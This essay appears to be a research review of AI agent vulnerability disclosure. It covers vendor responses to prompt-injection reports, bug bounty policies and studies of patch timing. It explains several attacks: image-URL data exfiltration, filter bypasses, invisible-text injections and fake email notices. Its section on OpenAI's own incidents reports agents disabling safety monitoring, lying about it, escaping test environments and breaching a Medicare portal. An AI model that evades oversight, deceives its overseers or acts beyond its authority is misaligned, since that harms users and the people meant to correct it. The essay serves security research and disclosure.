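| GitHub Copilot | 1 | Fixed | Report on June 29, fix on August 12 |
| Devin | 3 | Open | Report on April 6 |
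| OpenHands | 2 | Open | Report on March 13 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | Open | Report in October 2024, mitigation around August 2025 |
| Google's Jules | 1 | Open | Report on May 26 |
| Cline | 1 | Open | Report on May 29 |

Eight of the 17 flaws were still open when the posts about them appeared. Vendors had already fixed the other nine, so the posts can't have caused those fixes. The prospect of publication might have. Amazon's fixes arrived in the two weeks before the series began, which is consistent with that explanation, but Rehberger had reported one of the Amazon flaws only on July 5, so an ordinary quick repair would have produced much the same dates. GitHub Copilot's fix came out on the same day as the post, and Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* adds that Microsoft was already tracking the problem internally when the report arrived. The series is an unlikely cause of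 the Claude Code fix. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic fixed the flaw 11 days after the report, and the post followed two months later.

The posts seem to have had more effect on what vendors told their customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had told Rehberger that it would publish no advisory or CVE record for one of the flaws in Amazon Q, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Seven weeks after the posts, AWS published a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which begins by naming them and tells customers which versions are affected and how to upgrade. Similarly, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) shows that the CVE number for Claude Code dates from August 12, the day after Rehberger's post, although the fix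 dated from early June. A late notice still helps anyone running an old version of Amazon Q, but it helped Claude Code users less because that program updates itself.

The vendors of the eight open flaws mostly ignored private messages. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* recounts that Cognition acknowledged the Devin report within days, then answered no questions about a fix for four months. All-Hands AI, the maker of OpenHands, had not looked at the report on its product after two weeks. Rehberger then opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was reading security reports, and someone confirmed that they would look at his. He heard nothing more until August 9, when Embrace The Red published *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* and All-Hands AI replied the same day. Rehberger wasn't sure whether the post or an email he had sent the day before had prompted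 the reply.

He had also opened a public ticket at Cline after 35 days without an answer, and the developers closed it the same day without discussing a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. These two tickets suggest that mild public pressure easily gets a small vendor to acknowledge a report, which takes almost no effort, but is much less likely to get the problem fixed.

### What repetition did to the slow vendors

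Cline's later record gives little reason to hope that bad publicity reforms a vendor. In late August 2025, the security firm Mindgard sent Cline a report about another way to leak secrets, and in November it published the details in *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025). Cline added mitigations in version 3.35.0, including better detection of injections, as Cyber Security News' *Cline AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities Enables Prompt Injection, Code Execution* reported, but Mindgard complained of the delay. Khan's report arrived six weeks after Mindgard's publication, and nobody answered it. Even after two rounds of public criticism, nobody was watching the channels for security reports. Cline promised to monitor them only in February, after Khan's post.

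Windsurf, a coding tool that featured in four of the August posts, was no quicker. The security firm HiddenLayer reported a flaw on August 1, 2025, and its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no reply by October 17, when it was published. Tenable (2025), another security firm, suggested a solution to Windsurf on September 5 and was still asking for an update on October 9. Windsurf may have had other troubles, since Cognition had bought the company in July and was already neglecting reports about its own product, Devin.

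Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, summarized the first 15 posts in *The Summer of Johann*. He suggests that most of the flaws vendors left open were ones they could not fix without making the tool much less useful. This fits Devin, which can run commands and reach the whole internet because customers want it to work unsupervised.

Data leaks through images have kept appearing in new agents, although they are easy to prevent. In this attack, a prompt injection makes the agent display an image from the attacker's server and put stolen data into the image's address. When the chat window loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker. The vendor can prevent this by refusing to load images from unfamiliar sites, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat in May 2023. More than two years later, Rehberger was still finding the leak or a close variant in ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin,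 OpenHands, Jules, Amp and Cline. Several of these products did not exist in 2023, and their developers could have read about the problem before writing any code.

Rehberger thinks a message sometimes has to be repeated many times before it becomes common knowledge. This one has been repeated often; Willison has filed 45 posts on his blog under "exfiltration attacks", his name for injections that steal private data. But information about one product's flaw does little to protect the next product if its developers aren't looking for that information, or if they want to launch first and deal with security later.

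Some delays have nothing to do with AI. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that attackers could exploit without prompt injection. A developer only had to open a project containing a malicious file with the name of a common program. Mindgard reported the flaw on December 15, 2025, and published after more than six months and 197 new versions of Cursor without a fix. With that many releases, the company presumably had time to fix an ordinary bug.

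### The link filter OpenAI had to repair repeatedly

The image leak in ChatGPT shows that a vendor can respond to a report, announce an improvement and still be dealing with the same weakness years later. Rehberger told OpenAI about the leak in April 2023, when the company had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a filter called url_safe to control which addresses ChatGPT could load. At first it protected only the website, and the iPhone app remained vulnerable.

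In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a prompt injection could also plant false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. A month later he sent a complete demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT leak every later conversation. Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* dates the fix to September 2024. None of the second report was public when OpenAI received it. OpenAI apparently changed its mind because the harm was now hard to dispute, so a working exploit can persuade a vendor without being published.

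In October 2024, Rehberger reported ways around the filter. ChatGPT trusted a Microsoft domain where anyone could rent storage and read the log of incoming requests, so an attacker could send stolen data there and collect it from the log. He presented bypasses at Black Hat Europe that year. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, some still worked when he opened the Month of AI Bugs with this flaw on August 1, 2025.

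OpenAI strengthened the filter around that time. It had probably started the work before the series appeared, because Rehberger noticed relevant changes to ChatGPT before he published. The post may still have brought the release forward. The conference talk is a more plausible cause of the work, although eight months is a long time to react to a talk.

The new version of the filter checks whether OpenAI's own web crawler has already seen an address. If ChatGPT has made the address up, for example by adding stolen data to the end, the filter treats it as unsafe. OpenAI explained this in a paper that Rehberger praised for its openness. His Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, points out that an attacker can still spell out a secret by using a separate known page for each letter and having ChatGPT visit the pages in order. OpenAI's paper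 mentions the same trick. An attacker could leak a password this way, but leaking a year of conversations would be slow. Tenable also found a way past the filter using links that pass through Microsoft's Bing search engine, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI patched some of Tenable's findings.

Bargury argued that restricting what an agent can reach should last longer than blocking one prompt. This restriction did last, in that each version made the attack harder. But an attacker needs only one weak site on a list of trusted sites, and for almost two years outsiders found the weak ones before OpenAI removed them. Repeated reports were useful here because each described a different vulnerability.

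A fixed weakness in GitHub Copilot may have recurred in a similar way. In a post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, a researcher says he bypassed the August 2025 fix and that Microsoft released a second fix under a new CVE number.

### When the vendor calls it expected behaviour

Three of the cases in the first table led to little change in the software. In each, the vendor had a reason for not treating the report as an ordinary bug.

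Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that he could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub (which Microsoft owns) by writing instructions in titles and comments on GitHub. The agents held secret keys and could run commands, so they could publish the keys where he could read them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received his submission in October 2025, paid him $100 in November and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub first called the problem a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337. When the story came out, none of them had published an advisory or a CVE record, so security teams running older versions had received no notice from them.

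Google and Anthropic made narrow changes. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added warnings to the instructions its agent receives, and Anthropic removed one command the attack had used. Guan says the agents kept far more powers than their jobs require. He didn't retest Anthropic's agent after the change, so his statement that the attack still works in principle is a prediction. The companies had confirmed the flaws and paid for them before he published, and the press coverage doesn't explain either decision.

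GitHub's reason was that Guan had demonstrated a known limitation of the architecture. Anthropic's documentation gives a different reason. It says the review tool is meant for code from trusted contributors, and that people who let it read strangers' contributions accept more risk and should restrict its permissions. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if customers know about it. But reviewing strangers' contributions is a natural use for a tool that looks for security problems, and people who installed it before the documentation became clear had no reason to reread it.

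Anthropic made a similar argument to the security firm OX about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its standard for connecting AI models to tools. In MCP's stdio mode, software starts a tool by running a command on the same computer. OX objected that the software doesn't check the command first, so an attacker who can change the command can take over the machine. Anthropic replied that running commands is an explicit part of how stdio works, and it changed the documentation. It gave this answer privately in January 2026, three months before the story broke, so the answer was not an excuse invented for the press.

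Anthropic has a point, because a program that starts other programs has to run commands and can't know which ones a developer wants. But if thousands of developers each have to write a filter to check those commands, many will get it wrong or never hear that they need one. Anthropic's Python kit for MCP has 73 million downloads, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists over 32,000 code projects that depend on it. Flowise, one of the affected companies, added a filter that failed. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, a small share of the 200,000 it estimates are exposed but enough to show that a sentence in the documentation doesn't reach everyone.

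The same disagreement arises over invisible text. Some Unicode characters don't appear on screen but still reach the model, so an attacker can hide instructions in an innocent-looking bug report. Rehberger understood that Anthropic had no plans to change how Claude handles these characters, which left every company that builds on Claude, including Amazon, to filter them out. Google accepted a report about its Gemini models as a valid bug in February 2024. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* showed the attack still working in August 2025 on Jules, which Google had since launched on top of Gemini. As far as Rehberger knew, only OpenAI removed such text before it reached the model. That weakens the argument that application developers should do the filtering, because a single change by OpenAI protected all the applications built on its models.

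### Claude's file leak, before and after Cowork

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer, launched in January 2026. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden text in a document could make it send the user's files to an attacker. Cowork blocked most outside connections but allowed those to Anthropic's servers. The hidden text contained instructions to upload the files there using the attacker's account.

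Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's behaviour. He published his findings on October 28. Two days later, Anthropic told him that such data leaks were in scope after all and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process.

Publicity is the most likely reason for that reversal, given how quickly it came. But the reversal changed only how Anthropic classified the flaw, and Cowork went on sale 11 weeks later with the flaw still unfixed. Anthropic had responded to the first wave of attention with an apology. After PromptArmor's post, it told The Register that it would update the virtual machine in which Cowork runs. It may have promised a technical change this time because more was at risk, since Cowork could reach a folder of personal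 files and the chat product could usually read only what a user had uploaded.

This case also shows the harm in calling a security flaw a model problem. OpenAI had done the same with Rehberger's memory report in 2024. Both companies were right that the model had been fooled, but in both cases ordinary engineers could have blocked the route by which data escaped.

### Four attacks in ten days

In July 2026, Constantin reported four attacks together, including one that exploited the Claude for Chrome flaw and one that poisoned an agent's memory. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, and another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Browsers already label clicks that come from a program, so the missing check should be easy to add. Protecting an agent's memory is harder, because a useful memory has to store things the agent has read.

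A burst like this is a poor test of whether publicity gets vendors to fix flaws. The article appeared on July 20, too soon to credit the coverage with a repair. The four teams also addressed different companies about different flaws, which put less pressure on any one vendor than four stories about the same product would have. Readers, however, got the same alarm four times, so the burst is more relevant to the question of alarm fatigue.

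### OpenAI publishes its own incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On October 20 it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News (October 2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

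These incidents differ from prompt injection, but they are still relevant to the effects of publicity, because a company that reports its own failures can't be surprised by the news and has no researcher's deadline to meet. Most of the cases were months old when OpenAI published them. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age covered the breach in November 2026 under the headline *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

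By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing, because it exempts research.

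The disclosures almost certainly contributed to the Commission's interest, since outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company's tests. They affected regulators more than any of the researchers' posts did. But a company that is investigated after publishing its failures has a reason to publish fewer of them, unless the law also punishes silence.

### Fixes that leave no story

All these cases became known because somebody decided to publish. Guan says that Anthropic silently patched a way around the network restrictions in Claude Code, and SecurityWeek could report it only because he spoke up. If he had said nothing after the patch, the public would not know that the private report worked. The Codex flaw could easily have gone unreported too, because OpenAI had finished its repairs two months before anyone wrote about them.

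Leaving out cases like these makes private reporting look worse than it is. A researcher whom the vendor has ignored for five months has more reason to go public than one who gets a quick answer, and a routine fix makes a weak news story. Somebody who reads only the news stories will conclude that vendors act only when the press embarrasses them.

Some failures also never become public. Some researchers give up when their emails go unanswered, and others accept a bounty and say nothing while the flaw stays open. Leaving out these cases makes vendors look better than they are. The two errors work in opposite directions, and case histories can't show which is larger, because only the vendors have complete records of the private reports they receive.

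## How AI vendors handle reports: policies and counts

Most vendors don't publish their records of private reports, but many publish rules about which reports they want. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) studied these rules at 264 AI vendors, which they found through product lists from the market research firm Gartner. The vendors include model developers, makers of AI applications and sellers of data science tools.

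Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws. Another 21 offered only a contact address or form. About 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bug bounty programme. Piao and colleagues may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. Anyone who finds a flaw in a product from one of those 96 vendors has no obvious way to report it privately, so publishing may be the only way to get the vendor's attention.

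### Which flaws vendors want to hear about

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies put each type of flaw in scope, meaning the vendor accepts reports of it. In the table, model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and jailbreaking means getting a model to break its rules.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
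|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is therefore ten mentions out of 14. Even if each came from a different vendor, only about 4% of the 264 vendors explicitly invited such reports. The rest may still accept them. Cursor's policy, for example, didn't mention AI, but the company patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run commands.

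How a researcher describes an attack may affect whether the vendor accepts the report. Every policy that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, and prompt injection is one way to get that access. A vendor may therefore be more likely to accept a report titled "A stranger can read your customers' files" than one titled "prompt injection", even when both describe the same attack.

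Vendors gave various reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight saw no demonstrable harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the results consistently. Only two said patching was impossible. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to exclude jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

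Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors proactive because their policies explain where AI reports should go. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and describe in some detail what they accept. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

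The largest group, with 115 vendors, does not mention AI. The remaining 103 are labeled "restrictive", which is misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Those seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, five more than the study's count of 48 vendors that mention AI, so the boundaries between the groups are only approximate.

Vendors that pay for AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for both kinds, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less.

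### Did publicity change the policies?

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages to trace 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors. They compared the timing with 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. They also looked at papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. (The abstract gives 260 papers and the methods section 359.)

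Vendors' policies generally came after both the research and the first public incidents. Researchers were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and the first public incidents in the comparison date from 2012. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it excluded the company's AI product. Researchers published a model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

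The delay appears much shorter for prompt injection only because the study dates Asana's offer to consider such reports to 2020, which is doubtful. The study gives the month as March in one passage and June in another, and Willison didn't name prompt injection until 2022. Asana may have added the offer later to an older page. Without Asana, the study gives no firm date for when a vendor first accepted these reports.

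The order of events is weak evidence that publicity works, because a vendor can hardly write a rule about an attack that nobody has described. Vendors also had other reasons to update their policies. About 70% of the AI mentions date from 2023 and 2024, when many companies were adding generative AI to their products and had to decide which reports about it to accept. To isolate the effect of publicity, the study would have had to compare vendors named in incidents with similar vendors that were not. Even then, it would show only that vendors changed their rules, not that they fixed the weaknesses.

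Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents in the database, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. OpenAI appeared most often in the misinformation cases and called these issues "strictly out of scope", partly because solving them takes a lot of research. Because the database favours newsworthy cases, it is a reasonable record of what got publicity, though a poor one of how much harm AI does. Heavy coverage evidently wasn't enough to get these problems into most disclosure policies. Vendors may be working on them outside those policies, but the pattern is consistent with vendors accepting reports mainly of flaws they think they can fix.

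### What happened to reports sent in bulk

Academics who test many agents at once can count what happens to their reports. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) attacked email agents with messages that imitate technical notices, such as a false warning that the mailbox is full, so that the agent treats forwarding or deleting mail as routine maintenance. They hijacked all 63 applications they tested in fewer than two attempts on average.

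Wu and colleagues reported the risk to 67 vendors, the makers of 63 applications and four frameworks (toolkits for building agents). All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE records, but the flaws in those records were still unfixed when the paper came out. Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers to keep attackers from looking up the vulnerable products, which also kept customers from looking them up.

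Wu and colleagues built a mitigation that queries the email provider to see whether the mailbox is really full, then checks whether the proposed action suits the user's task. It stopped all 480 of their test attacks, but they designed it against their own attack, so it may work less well against others.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents and got five of them to run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. Their table lists 15 issues they reported. Vendors fixed two and assigned them CVE records, and three were duplicates of earlier reports (two, according to the paper's text). The other ten have no stated outcome. Two out of 15 isn't a reliable fix rate, because the table leaves out reports that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. But a vendor had patched at least one of the duplicates, so more than two of the flaws were fixed.

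Three papers from the summer of 2026 add smaller or less complete counts. *Exposed by Design* covers MCP servers, which provide agents with tools. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* covers tricking agents into trusting an attacker's code repository, and *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* covers agents that make payments.

| Study | Private reports | Outcome when the study appeared |
|---|---|---|
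| Wu and colleagues | 67 vendors | 22 acknowledged the risk; 16 CVE records for flaws still unfixed |
| Lee and colleagues | 15 listed issues | 2 fixed with CVE records, 3 duplicates, 10 with no stated outcome |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | 68 advisories | 19 public, 49 still under embargo |
| *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) | 4 vendors | Google filed a bug for review; GitHub ruled the report out of scope |
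| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) | 3 vendors | Google's bounty programme declined; the other two had not replied |

These rows can't be added up because some count vendors and others count flaws. In *Exposed by Design*, an advisory became public when the maintainer acknowledged it or when the 90-day embargo ran out, so a public advisory doesn't mean the flaw was fixed. Some flaws may also disappear without a fix, since 42% of the servers found in one scan were unreachable three days later.

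Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 53 known flaws in 45 MCP servers and judged the response to them "generally slow and inadequate" (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, 2026). An attacker could make one server, which converts web pages into text, fetch private pages. A contributor added a filter, but a user then pointed out that attackers could still bypass it.

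Maintainers of ordinary software also fixed only 5 to 26% of flaws reported in bulk, according to *SoK* (2026), and this share was already low before language models began finding flaws. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, though some maintainers had only recently heard about theirs. The academics' results are therefore weak evidence that AI vendors are unusually negligent. A single report to a large company can go much better. Anthropic fixed the core of one flaw in its Claude Code tool for GitHub within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

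The academics reported privately, so their counts mostly describe how vendors behaved before any publicity. Vendors had fixed few of the reported weaknesses, so publicity could still have prompted many more fixes. To find out whether it did, someone would have to retest the same agents some months after the papers appeared.

### When several companies share a flaw

An attack on an email agent can involve at least four parties. One developer supplies the model, which mistakes a fake notice for a real one, and another supplies the framework, which includes a tool for sending mail. The application's maker decides whether sending needs the user's approval, and the customer connects the agent to a mailbox containing private messages. Any of the four could reduce the danger, so each can plausibly tell a researcher to report the problem to another.

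*Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes an attack that exploits language models' tendency to sometimes invent the names of code repositories. An attacker can register such a name and wait for agents to fetch the malicious code. GitHub replied that letting people use available names is expected behaviour and that the risk came from agents trusting what they find. That is fair, because the attacker hadn't bypassed any of GitHub's controls, but it leaves the researcher to find and persuade the maker of every affected agent.

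Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in a coding agent that lets extension makers decide whether their tools need the user's approval. Seven of the ten most-installed extensions they checked didn't ask for it. One was a Microsoft web search tool, although the agent's own tool for fetching web pages always asks. A researcher could report all seven, but other extension makers might also skip approval. The agent's maker could fix the problem for every extension by requiring approval itself, so the maker seems the best recipient for a report.

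Application makers often can't change the model they use, which may be why few of them have rules for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers had an AI disclosure programme, compared with 17% of other vendors. They recommend that application makers either pass reports on to the model provider or say publicly whose model they use.

### What users lose when there is no CVE record

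A vendor can pay a bounty to the person who found a flaw without telling customers about it. Security teams use scanners that compare their installed software with public lists of flaws. If a flaw isn't listed, the scanner can't detect it, and the team doesn't know it needs to update. This matters most for people who deliberately stay on an older version so that an update can't break their work. The Next Web raised this problem about the GitHub agents that Guan hijacked.

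Customers may need to act even after the fix reaches them, because updating the agent doesn't cancel a key that an attacker has already stolen. Customers can use a notice with the affected versions and dates to identify which keys to replace and which logs to check, even when the vendor fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Anthropic has defended releasing one fix without an advisory. Guan had reported a hole in Claude Code's sandbox, which is meant to limit what the agent can reach. In *Even Claude agrees*, an article about the dispute, Anthropic said it had already found and fixed the hole and that "anyone can view" the change in its public code. But few customers read every code change, while attackers have good reason to look for security fixes. The Dirty Frag exploit came from someone who noticed a fix in public code. Attackers can therefore learn of a flaw from a quiet fix before the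 people running the old version hear of it.

Missing records also distort research. Shi and colleagues found 35 of their 53 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built on CVE records, and the other 18 only by reading complaints on GitHub. A researcher who relied on the database alone would have missed a third of the flaws and couldn't have measured how quickly anyone fixed them.

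Vendors do sometimes publish records. In August 2026 researchers demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic also assigned a CVE number, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Four months earlier, the press had criticized Anthropic and Google for publishing no records of Guan's findings. That criticism may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but Claude Code had already received a CVE number in 2025.

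Some dangers can't have a CVE record because no product is defective. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who had turned off approval for their coding agents' commands. The agents could reach a live company database, and two of the agents deleted tables from it. No harm was done because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

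Salomon and colleagues want companies to keep their own record of such a setup and close it only after they have limited the agent's powers, added a check or formally accepted the risk. All three work for a security company, and one anonymized story doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, their proposal addresses a gap, because if a company blocked one command, the agent could still do similar damage with another.

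### The 2025 proposals for AI flaw reporting

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) announced proposals by 34 authors, who were concerned that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others, while the person who finds it may tell only one company or nobody. They proposed a standard report form and asked vendors to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also wanted vendors to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. They called for a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company and decide when to make it public.

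Vendors have made the most progress on legal protection. In Piao and colleagues' sample, two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised some protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else does. But the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. An application maker can't use it to authorize tests of another company's model, so the promise is least useful for the shared flaws that worried Longpre and Appel.

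The standard form now exists as a demonstration. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with anywhere from seven to 53 fields. It also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. Its own form has six required fields and can address one report to many organizations. When the form launched in July, only a few organizations were receiving reports through it and several others had promised to connect, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The form does part of the proposed centre's job, but it doesn't set publication dates or negotiate with vendors.

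Few of the policies that Piao and colleagues collected offered to pay for reports of safety flaws. Their data ends in August 2025, only five months after the proposals, so it can't show whether vendors have changed their policies since.

Easier reporting could make report overload worse. Zhu and colleagues say that telling a dozen companies about a flaw can take a researcher a day or more. If researchers can notify them all with one click, each company will probably receive more reports. A standard format might help companies spot duplicates, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it saves recipients time.

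While Longpre and colleagues were designing the form, organizations that receive reports told them it was critical to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, because this helps determine what to handle first. Of the 12 systems, only those of CERT/CC and Google included this question. By these organizations' own account, then, publicity can get a flaw handled sooner, though perhaps ahead of more dangerous ones.

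## Patch records: do vendors fix disclosed flaws sooner?

For hundreds of flaws in ordinary software, researchers know when the vendor heard of the problem, when it became public and when a patch came out. With those dates they can compare public flaws with secret ones, which they can't do with case histories. Nobody has yet assembled such records for AI agents.

### How the main study worked

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang published the main study in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They followed 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT/CC, which passed private reports on to vendors, and from SecurityFocus, which published flaws. Because several vendors often shipped the same flaw and each could patch it at its own pace, they counted each pair of vendor and flaw separately, for a total of 1,429.

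Simply comparing the average patch times of public and secret flaws would be misleading. Some vendors had released no patch by the end of the study, and leaving those cases out would make vendors look faster than they were. A flaw can also become public while it waits for a patch. If a finder reports it privately on March 1 and publishes it on April 15, the first 45 days of waiting shouldn't be attributed to disclosure, because the flaw was still secret.

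A hazard model deals with both problems. It estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. Pairs without a patch still count, up to the last day they were observed. The model treats a flaw as undisclosed until the day it becomes public and as disclosed from then on. The hazard ratio is the daily patching rate for disclosed flaws divided by the rate for undisclosed ones.

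Disclosure made vendors nearly 2.5 times as likely to patch. Instant disclosure, in which the public learns of a flaw as soon as the vendor does, brought patches about 35 days earlier. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found that disclosure made vendors 2.37 times as likely to patch and brought patches forward by almost 29 days. The two versions draw on the same sources, so their agreement shows only that the result held after some changes in the analysis.

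Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Both kinds of vendor were faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful technical analysis. If so, a vendor's speed depends partly on who reports the flaw, regardless of what the public knows. AI vendors have no equivalent of CERT/CC that routinely brings them prompt injection reports, though the coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 would partly fill that gap.

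### What a ratio of 2.5 does to the wait

Suppose vendors patch 2% of the remaining flaws each day while the flaws are secret and 5% a day once they are public. They would then patch about half the secret flaws in 34 days (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5) and about half the public ones in 14 days (0.95^14 ≈ 0.5). The table adds a flaw that becomes public on day 45, which is CERT/CC's disclosure deadline.

| When the flaw becomes public | Half have a patch by about | Average wait | Still unpatched after 90 days |
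|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 34 | 50 days | 16% |
| On day 45 | Day 34 | 38 days | 4% |
| Immediately | Day 14 | 20 days | 1% |

With these invented rates, publication on day 45 doesn't change the median patch time, because more than half the flaws already have a patch by then. It speeds up the slower fixes, cutting the share of flaws still unpatched after 90 days from 16% to 4%. Looking only at median patch times can therefore miss most of a deadline's effect.

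The ratio also multiplies the rate at which vendors were already fixing a flaw. For an ordinary bug that they would have fixed within weeks, 2.5 is a large gain. For prompt injection as a class, the daily chance of a complete fix is close to zero. If it were 0.01%, 96% of such flaws would still be unpatched after a year if kept secret, and 91% if made public. Even if Arora and his co-authors measured the effect perfectly, their result gives little hope of a fix for the general weakness, though it is much more encouraging for specific bugs like the missing check in Claude for Chrome.

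### Why the flaws went public

The study's weakness is that the people who found the flaws chose whether to keep them secret or publicize them, so flaws were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The finders' reasons may have affected patch times regardless of publicity.

Severity is the most obvious of these. If finders took the most dangerous flaws to CERT/CC and posted the rest on a mailing list, vendors would have patched the privately reported flaws quickly because they were dangerous, and disclosure would look less effective than it is. The model adjusts for severity, but severity scores are crude and leave out some of what a vendor knows about its own product.

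Finders' impatience would have a similar effect. Some publish because the vendor has ignored them, as Khan did with Cline after five weeks of silence. These vendors are already slow, so their patches will tend to be late for reasons unrelated to publication.

Coordination has the opposite effect. A finder who hears that a patch is nearly ready may time publication to match. The patch then arrives within days of the disclosure, and the model treats it as a result of the disclosure even though it was coming anyway. Google's fix for Gemini CLI, three days before Tracebit's agreed publication date, may be an example.

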